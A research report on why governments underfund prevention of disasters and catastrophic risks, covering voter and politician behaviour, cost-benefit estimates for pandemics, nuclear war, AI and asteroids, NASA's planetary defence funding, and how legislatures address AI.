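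A rough calculation suggests that ignorance could explain the gap if very few voters knew about prevention. In the experiment by Gilens and colleagues, prevention increased definite support for the governor by 9.9 points when every respondent knew about it. If only one voter in a hundred knew, the gain would be about 0.1 points. Healy and Malhotra's results are compatible with a gain of that size, since they estimate that raising preparedness spending from $1 to $10 per person would produce anything from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 0.1. If one voter in ten had known, the gain would have been about a full point, and they should have detected it.

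The comparison is loose because it is between hypothetical governors and real presidents. But it implies that ignorance could explain the whole gap only if almost no voters knew about the spending, which is quite possible for a county's share of a federal flood programme. Voters probably also gave prevention less weight in a real election than in a survey about disasters.

Voters might reward prevention if it is well publicized. In the late 1990s, the US disaster agency FEMA ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the prevention work. Healy and Malhotra report that between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in these communities than elsewhere. They call this result only suggestive, because the communities may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't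 account for.

A disaster can also draw voters' attention to preparedness, but perhaps not for long. In late 2006, the year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. Respondents in 2008 could name only one priority instead of two, which explains some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

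Disaster relief doesn't always win votes. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina, but the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that early news coverage of the botched response mattered more to voters than the money that followed.

### What politicians believe about voters

A politician deciding what to fund has to guess how voters will react, so a mistaken belief about voters could hold back prevention even if the voters themselves would support it. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, examined this with surveys of more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada between 2020 and 2022. They asked the politicians to imagine that a major bridge in their municipality was in very poor condition, and to vote for one of two plans:

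- Plan A was a package of emergency repairs that would take a few months at most and keep the bridge open for another 10 years.
- Plan B was a new bridge that would last at least 60 years but take five years to build, with traffic diverted in the meantime.

Across 2,456 responses, a majority chose the new bridge every year. In 2021 the researchers rewrote the question to stress longer commutes, serious congestion and frustrated residents, and support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. The same fall appeared among the 629 politicians who answered both versions, so it didn't come from a change in who took part.

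In 2022, Sheffer and colleagues also asked politicians whether voters focus on the short term or the long term. Of those who answered, 48% leaned towards the short term, 35% leaned towards the long term, and the rest chose the midpoint. Politicians who placed voters at the short-term end of the scale were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who placed them at the long-term end. The time until the next election made no detectable difference, even when the researchers compared the same politician's answers in different years.

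That result counts against the simple view that approaching elections make politicians short-sighted. But Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so they may have had little to fear from voters. Elections might also matter only in the last few weeks before one, which would not show up in a measure in years. The finding about beliefs is also a correlation, and councillors who prefer quick fixes may find it convenient to think that voters do too.

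Politicians elsewhere also tend to have a low opinion of voters. Researchers asked 982 national and regional politicians and more than 12,000 citizens in 11 countries the same eight questions about voters. The politicians were much more likely to describe voters as focused on the short term and on single issues, and more likely to think that voters blame governments for events outside their control. Nearly three-quarters of the politicians held a broadly pessimistic view of how people vote, while citizens were more evenly divided. The politicians may be right, since they have more experience of elections than most citizens do, and citizens may flatter themselves when they describe voters.

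There is better evidence that legislators misjudge voters on disaster policy. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed US state legislators and the public, and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators were open to spending more on preparedness but said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues' account of the study, legislators also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. When members of the public learned what their state was spending, they thought on average that both budgets should be about six times larger.

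Legislators who expect no reward for preparedness have little reason to tell voters about it. Voters then don't hear about it and can't reward it, which seems to confirm what the legislators believed. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short concludes that officials are wrong to expect voters to punish them for spending on prevention, provided the spending isn't wasteful, both parties back it, and officials explain why it is necessary. Support from both parties may be the hardest condition to meet in a polarised legislature.

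### Close elections and visible projects

Political economists have long argued that politicians cut long-term investment when they fear losing, because voters will see the benefits only after the election. Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, tested this with a survey answered by 3,925 Swedish local councillors. Most of the analysis covers councillors whose parties were in the governing coalition.

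Cronert and Nyman asked councillors how a coalition that wanted to improve its chances of re-election would change its policies. The councillors thought it was more likely to increase investment than to cut it, which counts against the idea that electoral competition makes politicians cut investment. But they considered neither very likely, and few thought that increasing investment would win votes.

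Councillors might not admit to putting elections first, so the survey also included a list experiment. It described a proposed bike path and asked how many of several circumstances would make the councillor less likely to support it, without asking which ones. Half of the councillors saw four circumstances. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth, that construction wouldn't start until after the next election. The second group's average count was 0.175 higher, which implies that the delay would make about 17% of councillors less likely to support the path. The effect was more than three times larger among those who thought their party had about an even chance of staying in power than among those who were certain it would.

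Close elections seem to favour projects that voters can see before they vote. A bike path or a new school is visible as soon as construction starts, even if most of the benefit comes decades later. In earlier work on Swedish municipalities from 1998 to 2018, Cronert and Nyman found that investment was higher when the governing parties faced an even chance of losing than when they were sure to win. A stockpile of protective equipment is also an investment, but it is much less visible to voters.

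How a project is paid for may matter more. In another experiment, councillors considered an environmentally friendly power plant that would be worth more than it cost. On average, they leaned towards supporting it if it required postponing possible tax cuts and spending increases, but slightly against it if it required a temporary tax rise or spending cut. Average support differed by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The cost to residents could be identical in both cases, but people generally mind losing something they have more than missing out on a gain.

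### Conditions for long-term policy

The political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension reforms in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States to study why governments sometimes impose costs now for larger benefits later. According to Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, Jacobs concluded that politicians are more likely to do this when they are electorally safe. A government with a comfortable lead can lose a few votes over a reform and still win re-election.

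Jacobs also found that organised groups will accept a costly reform if it benefits their members in the long run and they can't shift the cost to somebody else. They have less reason to agree if they can shift it to a weaker group.

The Swedish results seem to contradict the point about safety because the policies were different. Raising pension contributions hurts identifiable people immediately and builds nothing they can see. Ogami's review of 57 studies finds this kind of variation throughout. Some show that democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years. Another found that US House members from both parties, including those who had taken a lot of money from oil and gas companies, were more likely to vote for environmental measures before an election. An approaching election makes politicians pay more attention to voters, which helps or hurts a long-term policy depending on whether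 voters like it.

Besides electoral safety, several conditions appear to make long-term policy easier:

| Condition | Evidence in the review |
|---|---|
| Opposition parties share power | Swedish councillors see less conflict between investing and winning votes when they think successors are unlikely to reverse the policy |
| Affected industries take part in negotiations | Rich countries that involve employers and unions in policymaking adopt stricter climate policies |
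| Losers get compensation | US legislators from districts with many carbon-intensive jobs are more willing to vote for tough climate policies where unemployment benefits are generous |
| News coverage explains the problem | US local politicians who had faced an opponent were more willing to raise fees for infrastructure after learning of local coverage of failures |
| Public finances are healthy | Spending on infrastructure and research tends to suffer when governments reduce deficits |

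Voters' impatience matters less than one might expect. In a US experiment on pension reform, Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that people were reluctant to support long-term investment mainly because the policy was complicated and they didn't trust the government to deliver it. The two later found more support for a tax to fund infrastructure when rules made it difficult to divert the money. Politicians can address distrust more easily than impatience, for example by putting the money in a protected fund.

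But very long waits do reduce support. A Finnish experiment found that people accepted policies whose benefits would arrive in 5 to 10 years, but support dropped significantly when the wait was 20 to 30 years. Trust in politicians made no difference to support for policies with those longer waits. Several European surveys found that support for investment in education also fell a lot when paying for it meant cutting pensions or unemployment benefits.

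### From floods to unprecedented catastrophes

Among catastrophic risks, these findings apply best to pandemics. In their 2023 survey, Gilens and colleagues asked some people about natural disasters and others about public health disasters, and support for prevention spending was nearly identical in both groups. But respondents had just lived through COVID-19. Support for more spending on prevention had already fallen by 6.6 points since 2021, compared with 3.0 points for relief, so the results might be different in a survey ten years from now.

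The $15 figure doesn't apply to nuclear war or engineered pathogens. It comes from thousands of comparisons between a county's spending and the damage that followed, and no such comparisons exist for these risks. A programme against one of them might avoid far more than $15 of expected loss per dollar, or it might avoid none.

Voters may also be harder to persuade to prepare for a disaster that has never happened. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that information about past disaster losses could motivate support for preparedness without asking people to make difficult predictions about the future. A politician can tell voters in a flood-prone state what the last ten floods cost, but has only predictions to offer about an unprecedented disaster.

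In Gailmard and Patty's model, that lack of evidence would make voters more suspicious. Suppose again that a quarter of politicians are corrupt, but that honest ones now find prevention worthwhile in only one case out of ten. Out of 200 politicians, 50 corrupt and 15 honest ones would spend money on it. A voter who saw the spending should think the politician was 77% likely to be corrupt, compared with 40% in the flood example. Real politicians are unlikely to get rich from asteroid surveys, but voters might suspect an agency or company of exaggerating a threat to get funding, and the same logic would apply.

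The comparison with relief also makes no sense for catastrophes that would cause human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive relief. Prevention would have to compete with schools, pensions and tax cuts instead. Gilens and colleagues' governor experiment comes closest to testing this, because the governor had to raise taxes and cut other programmes, but Gilens and colleagues didn't specify which programmes. The European surveys suggest that naming them would reduce support.

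The bridge choice differs from catastrophe prevention in ways that could make prevention either harder or easier to justify to voters. Everyone could see that the bridge was failing, and a new one would certainly be useful, whereas money spent on preventing a catastrophe might never make a visible difference. But the new bridge meant five years of traffic jams, while many measures against rare threats, such as telescopes that search for asteroids, cause voters no inconvenience.

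Elections probably offer little incentive for cheap measures of that kind, but they probably aren't much of an obstacle either. Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness, but found no clear evidence that they punished it. A legislator who cares about asteroids can therefore work on the issue without much electoral risk, if colleagues agree and the agenda has room. Strict rules for laboratories or weapons programmes would still face the organised opposition described earlier, even if most voters never hear of the rules.

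## How much is spent on catastrophic risks, and how much would be justified?

NASA had $296.7 million for planetary defence in 2024, according to its *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). Planetary defence means finding asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth and learning how to deflect them. Asteroids are unusual in having their own budget line. The US budget has no line for catastrophic risk as a whole, so any total depends on which programmes one counts.

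### Adding up a risk budget

To estimate how much is spent on a risk, analysts list the programmes that reduce it and decide how much of each one to include. This is hard even for asteroids. The national strategy gives roles to 17 federal agencies and offices, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), but NASA's planetary defence budget line leaves out the other agencies' work.

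Most of the disagreement about how much is spent comes from programmes with several purposes. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on hospital preparedness, and could save $100 million of that if severe global pandemics were impossible. An analyst could reasonably give either figure as the government's spending on severe pandemics. But an analyst who counts the full $1 billion as a cost should also count the lives the programme saves in ordinary outbreaks, or the programme will look like worse value than it is.

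Totals for nuclear risk can differ even more. Someone who thinks deterrence prevents war might include the cost of the weapons, while someone who sees the weapons as the danger would count only arms control, inspections and similar work. The US Geological Survey monitors the Yellowstone supervolcano under a programme that also covers ordinary volcanoes. A very broad total might include money reserved by law for disaster mitigation, though most of that is spent on floods and storms.

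A single year's budget can also be misleading. The White House's 2025 plan showed planetary defence spending falling from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028, because NASA would have finished paying for most of a new space telescope, NEO Surveyor. For 2026, Congress gave the telescope more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

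The table below combines these budget figures with amounts for other risks from Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

| Risk | Amount | Kind of figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | $304.2 million | White House request for 2026 | $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, the rest for ground-based searches and other work |
| Asteroids | $300.0 million | Approved by Congress for 2026 | NEO Surveyor only |
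| Pandemics | $88.2 billion over five years | White House request in the 2023 budget | Prototype vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence |
| Nuclear war | Up to $10 billion over ten years | Shulman and Thornley's cost estimate | Arms control, inspections, safer command systems |
| AI | Up to $10 billion over ten years | Shulman and Thornley's cost estimate | Safety research and work on governance |
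| AI | $20 million | National Science Foundation grants in 2023 | Safety research |

Only the asteroid rows are recent official budget figures. The others are older requests, grants or proposals, so the table can't show which risk gets the most money now. The sums still vary widely. The pandemic request was about $17.6 billion a year, nearly 60 times the planetary defence budget.

### What an expected loss justifies

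A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, so a programme that cuts the chance by a tenth is worth up to $1 billion a year.

That figure does not account for risk aversion. Losing a dollar usually hurts more when people have fewer dollars left, so one huge loss is worse than many small ones that add up to the same amount. Suppose the $10 trillion loss fell equally on everyone in an economy that consumes $30 trillion a year. If we value consumption c at −1/c, a common formula, losing a third of a year's consumption is as bad as 50 separate losses of 1%, rather than the 33 that add up to the same amount. That raises the value of the programme from $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year.

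Some people would go further and give extra weight to deaths that happen together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would prioritize preventing the larger disaster.

Most people in surveys don't seem to share this preference. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) lists 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, people preferred the option with a chance of many deaths at once. Three found the opposite, and the rest were mixed. Most of the questions involved fewer than 1,000 people, and small changes in wording could reverse the answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about what people would want for a nuclear war, but they offer little support for automatically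 giving catastrophes extra weight.

### Why the values don't add up

If governments valued each catastrophe separately and added the results, they could end up with an absurd total. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck explained the problem in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). In their model, w₁ is the share of consumption that people would give up every year to avert one catastrophe, w₂ is the share they would give up to avert another, and w is the share they would give up to avert both. If γ measures risk aversion, and isn't equal to 1, then

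(1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 = [(1 − w₁)^(1−γ) − 1] + [(1 − w₂)^(1−γ) − 1]

Suppose γ is 2 and people would pay 20% of their consumption to avert either catastrophe alone. Under the formula, they would pay 33.3% to avert both, rather than 40%, because a further sacrifice hurts more once they have given up a fifth of their consumption.

Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 19% of whatever people have left:

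| Catastrophes averted | Most that people would pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Either one | 20.0% | 19.0% |
| Both | 33.3% | 34.4% |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but doing both is worse than doing neither. The best choice is to avert one catastrophe and accept the risk of the other.

The effect matters a great deal for proposals that would cost a tenth of the economy, but it nearly vanishes for small projects. If people would pay 0.1% of consumption to avert each of two catastrophes, they would pay 0.1998% to avert both, so adding the two amounts is accurate enough. NASA's planetary defence budget is about 0.001% of US economic output, so paying for asteroid searches hardly affects how much the country should spend on pandemics.

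### A case that leaves out future generations

Some arguments for spending on existential risk rest on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley wanted to know how much governments should spend if only people alive today mattered. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

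1. They propose a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. They assume that the measures would cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. With a world population of at most 9 billion, such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people. The measures would therefore save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
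4. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
5. They assume the benefit comes only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

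The result depends almost entirely on the 0.1-point figure. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious assumptions, the measures break even at about 0.06 points, or one world in 1,600.

Whether the measures could plausibly break even depends on how large the danger is. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a global catastrophe at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% a decade. At that level, the measures would need to remove about a thirtieth of the danger to break even. If the danger is ten times smaller, they would need to remove a third of it, which is much less plausible.

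Their plan is also mostly for pandemics. About 94% of the $319.6 billion in costs they itemise is for biological threats. The largest new project is a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would check waterways and wastewater across the US for signs of emerging pathogens. It would cost $122.4 billion over the decade.

The biological measures can also be justified without estimating the chance of unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the US about $16 trillion, by one estimate from 2020, and pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century. Preventing one in five of them would cut the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8%, which would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures' cost of about $30 billion a year. Without the observatory, the measures would cost about $18 billion a year and would need to prevent only about one in nine to break even.

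### How much for AI?

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, arrives at far larger sums for AI alone, and he also leaves future generations out of his main estimate. He starts from the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person ($85,000).

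What people should pay also depends on how much good the money does. In Jones's model, they choose what share of income, s, to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = e × δ × V

where e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. With what Jones considers low values (e = 0.01, δ = 1% and V = 180), the answer is about 1.8% of income.

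His full model starts with a 1% risk over ten years if nobody spends anything. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire economic output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the US should spend 15.8% of its output every year for a decade, or about $13,400 per person per year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

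| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

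The justified amount can also be zero, as it would be if the risk were 0.1% or if spending were five times less effective than in the main estimate. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The justified amount averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

Those proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they shouldn't be treated as odds. For example, he treated every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely. There is also no good evidence on how much a given amount of money would reduce AI risk. The model doesn't limit how quickly researchers and laboratories could put the money to use, but a field can't usefully absorb a sixth of the economy immediately. Jones also assumes that AI development will go ahead, so he doesn't compare spending on safety with slowing that development.

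Jones compares his figures with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US lost nearly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This shows that a country will accept very large costs to avoid deaths but, as Jones acknowledges, it doesn't show that 4% was the right amount. Most of that cost was also lost economic activity rather than government spending.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a related model to find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the risk is around 1%. It concludes that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But the 10% figure is an estimate of the most that people should pay for complete safety, which nobody can offer, so it can't show whether any particular research programme is worth its cost.

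### Doubts about the numbers

All these estimates depend on probabilities that nobody can check. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 0.02% to 0.5%, a 25-fold range, for the yearly chance of a US–Russian nuclear war starting from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. They also report that AI researchers' forecasts in one survey changed implausibly with minor changes to the wording of the questions.

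Uncertainty about a probability isn't a reason to treat it as zero. If the probability of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%, and almost all of the expected loss comes from the 1% case. Similarly, when a programme's effectiveness is uncertain, a small chance that it works very well can justify a trial.

But the economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that cost-benefit analysis, which averages over possible outcomes, can't give a usable answer if the probability of very bad outcomes doesn't fall quickly enough as they get worse. Other economists have disputed this, partly by questioning how his formula values extreme losses.

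Counting future generations creates a similar problem that philosophers call fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweighs everything else. Suppose extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, each worth $10 million. Cutting the risk by one in a billion would then be worth $10 billion, even though no study could detect a change that small. A government that reasoned this way might have to cut pensions and medical care to build underground refuges.

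Shulman and Thornley avoid most of this problem by counting only ordinary benefits to living people and relying on changes of about one in 1,000. They also argue that voters would never accept the alternative. A change that small still can't be observed in practice, but it is closer to the risks governments already regulate.

US agencies mostly calculate the value of a life from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average. The method is most reliable for small risks, because people can't pay more than they have. In Shulman and Thornley's cautious case, each person's risk falls by 5.5 in 10,000, which is fairly close to the usual range. Jones's main estimate concerns a 1% risk, 100 times the usual size. He partly corrects for this by assuming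 that each further sacrifice is more painful than the last.

Placing a lower value on a year of healthy life can still change the result. At $100,000 a year, the cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's plan is worth $412 billion and barely passes a cost-benefit test. At $50,000, a threshold some health economists use, it would be worth about $206 billion and fail. Shulman and Thornley consider that threshold outdated and expect many of the individual measures to pass anyway.

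### How Congress came to look for asteroids

Asteroids are the best example of a legislature acting on a rare threat before it causes a disaster. An early NASA report proposed a network of six telescopes costing about $50 million, but nobody built it. In July 1994, a comet hit Jupiter, which harmed nobody but gave astronomers and politicians an event that focused attention on the threat. In 1998, Congress told NASA to catalogue 90% of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's) at least a kilometre across within ten years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. NASA had almost reached that target by 2009, according to the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010).

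Objects of that size could disrupt the global climate. Smaller ones are much more common and could still kill millions. At a House hearing in October 2002, the NASA scientist David Morrison called the smaller objects the next logical target. Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, thought it was too early to extend the search and said NASA shouldn't take part if it used ground-based telescopes.

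Congress mandated a survey of near-Earth objects anyway. Representative Dana Rohrabacher introduced a bill in 2004 that did not become law, then tried again in March 2005. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) records that members considered the new bill with three others one morning in May and approved it by voice vote. It became law that December as part of a larger NASA act. The final version set a target of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020.

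So the bill needed very little floor or committee time and was attached to a larger bill, but funding was harder to get. The committee's version would have authorised $20 million a year for two years, but Congress passed the mandate without dedicated funding. Four years later, the administration still hadn't requested new money for it and Congress hadn't provided any, according to the National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*.

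Funding then grew quickly. The figures up to 2019 come from Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*:

| Year | NASA funding | Share of 140-metre objects found |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7 million | |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | 24% (September) |
| 2019 | $157 million | 40% (January) |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | 45% (April 2025) |

The danger hadn't changed, so Dreier looks for political explanations. A 2010 scientific report helped make the case for more spending, but the first big increases came when NASA was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. Later growth came mainly from DART, a mission that deliberately crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid in 2022 and changed its orbit. Congress began funding DART before NASA had formally proposed it. Dreier suspects Congress did so because a laboratory in Maryland would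 manage the mission and had no other planetary project planned.

The White House had already settled its request for the 2014 increase when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people. The explosion therefore did not prompt the request.

Much of the new money has yet to produce discoveries, because DART tested deflection and NEO Surveyor hasn't launched. That may be why the share of objects found rose only five percentage points between 2019 and 2025, although astronomers also revise their estimates of the total. Bruce Betts of The Planetary Society blames a lack of sensitive enough telescopes, according to ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026).

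Funding shortages also delayed NEO Surveyor's launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. Reaching the 90% target could take up to 12 years after launch, so NASA may meet it 20 years late. The telescope was still in development in October 2026 (NASA, 2026).

### Why the attention lasted

Asteroid detection kept its political support after missing its deadline by that much, when many programmes would have lost theirs. The numerical target is probably one reason. Anyone can compare 45% with 90%, so auditors and committees can ask about a specific shortfall. In 2020, NASA's inspector general recommended that the agency seek funding to finish the survey, and NASA later committed money to NEO Surveyor. A 2022 law required NASA to prioritise the telescope and report every year until it reached the target. A House subcommittee has since held another hearing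 on progress, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection*.

Few people oppose the search for asteroids, also because it costs little, gives work to laboratories and companies, and helps scientists who study asteroids for other reasons. Six in ten Americans call it a top priority for NASA. When the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget almost in half for 2026, it still asked for slightly more for planetary defence than NASA had received in 2024. A House committee's bill for 2027 includes $283.7 million to keep NEO Surveyor on schedule, according to the AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists.

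Politicians also get better information about asteroids than about most rare threats. In January 2025, the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose above 1%, and NASA's rules required it to notify the rest of the government. By February, more observations had reduced the estimate almost to zero.

Some parts of planetary defence still get little attention. In May 2025, only one full-time civil servant oversaw NASA's planetary defence office, with help from one contractor. The White House also proposed cancelling a mission to study Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide that will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in 2029.

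### Which risks get too little money?

The evidence for underspending is strongest for pandemics. Governments know roughly how often pandemics happen and how much the last one cost, and specific measures against them have estimated prices. The COVID-19 calculation is more relevant than the $15 estimate for ordinary disasters. By that calculation, the measures are worth funding if they prevent even a modest share of pandemics, assuming governments haven't already paid for them. The Nucleic Acid Observatory is the most doubtful item, because it makes up about two-fifths of the biological costs and nobody has run one on that scale.

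The case for spending billions of dollars on AI risk is reasonable, but the case for spending trillions is much weaker. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, a $10 billion programme over ten years would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Many experts put the risk above 1%, so a reduction that small seems achievable, though this is a judgement because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. Jones's figure of 15.8% of output requires much stronger assumptions about how effectively spending reduces the risk.

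The same low bar applies to nuclear war, but a lack of money may not be the main obstacle there. Many of the proposed measures, such as taking missiles off high alert and restoring limits on weapons, are decisions or agreements that cost little. Shulman and Thornley note that experts disagree about the measures' likely effects, and a bigger budget wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

Spending $300 million a year on asteroids is worthwhile if it removes a yearly chance of about one in 33,000 of losing $10 trillion. Congress clearly underfunded its own mandate in the years after 2005, and the delays left people exposed for longer than necessary. The current budget is less clearly too small, since NEO Surveyor is on schedule and now has most of the money it needs before launch. Any case for spending more on supervolcanoes would have to rest on better warning or on helping people survive, which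 these estimates don't cover.

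## How have legislatures divided their attention on AI?

Lawmakers are dealing with both the everyday harms of AI and its possible catastrophes, often in the same committees. The everyday harms include faked intimate images, unfair hiring software and chatbots that encourage self-harm. The possible catastrophes include AI-designed pathogens and systems that escape human control. Most bills and laws so far address the everyday harms, but several legislatures have also acted on catastrophic risk.

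### AI in 1.5 million speeches

For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They first searched for a broad list of AI-related words in each country's language, including words for automation and algorithms, so that they wouldn't miss relevant speeches. This search found 19,411 speeches.

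The researchers then used a language model to classify whether each of these speeches connected the technology to work, such as jobs, wages, skills or the monitoring of employees. The model labeled 5,317 as making that connection. Its labels matched a human coder's on 97.8% of 538 test speeches, and on 85.8% of another 190 that the researchers chose because they were hard to classify.

Speeches that matched the word list rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of these that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore rose from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%, which accounts for about 60% of the growth in attention to AI.

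Of the responses that speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2% were investment in AI and support for its adoption, 21.8% regulation and restriction, 20.6% training, and 2.3% compensation for workers. Members of governing parties were more likely than opposition members to describe AI as an opportunity.

The study didn't measure attention to catastrophic risk, because its detailed codes cover only work, but it does provide a rough upper limit. A speech about losing control of AI would almost certainly match the study's word list, so such speeches can't have made up more than about 1.7% of the total in early 2026, and the real share was probably far lower. The limit applies only to debates in the main chamber and counts all speeches equally, regardless of length.

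### What American states legislate about

Counts of US state AI legislation vary widely by source. MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* tracked 210 bills in 2025 because it looked only for those likely to affect private companies and left out changes to criminal law. State legislators introduced more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025.

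The table below combines these sources with the bill shares in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025). A dash means the source gives no separate figure. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio.

| Subject | Share of industry-related bills, 2025 | Laws enacted in 2025 (of 144) | Laws enacted by 1 July 2026 (of 109) |
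|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | – | 67 | – |
| Government use of AI | 14.6% | 22 | – |
| Hiring and employment | 9.6% | – | – |
| Chatbots | 3.8% | – | 14 |
| Frontier models | 2.9% | 2 | 0 |

Bills on frontier models were a small minority by any of these measures. The Forum also puts 5.4% of bills in a separate "AI safety" category. Even if all of those were about catastrophic risk, the two categories together would come to 8.3%.

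The exact proportions are much less certain. The University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026) counted 64 bills on deepfakes and biometrics in 2025, fewer than the 67 deepfake laws that MultiState.ai counted. The Florida team probably put many deepfake bills under other themes, such as labelling (91 bills) or child safety (72). Its largest theme was government use of AI, with 223 bills. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) describes this focus on concrete problems as typical of state legislatures.

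Counting laws also understates attention to frontier models. Only a few companies build these models, so one California law can cover most of the American developers, whereas each state has to add a deepfake offence to its own criminal code. Two laws out of 144 is therefore a poor estimate of the share of effort that went into catastrophic risk.

Chatbots became the most active area of AI legislation in 2026, with more than 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Fourteen became law, eight in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic-controlled ones. Most of the laws require companies to warn users that they aren't talking to a human and to address risks such as self-harm. Lawsuits and reports of chatbots allegedly encouraging young people to consider suicide had already drawn legislators' attention in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

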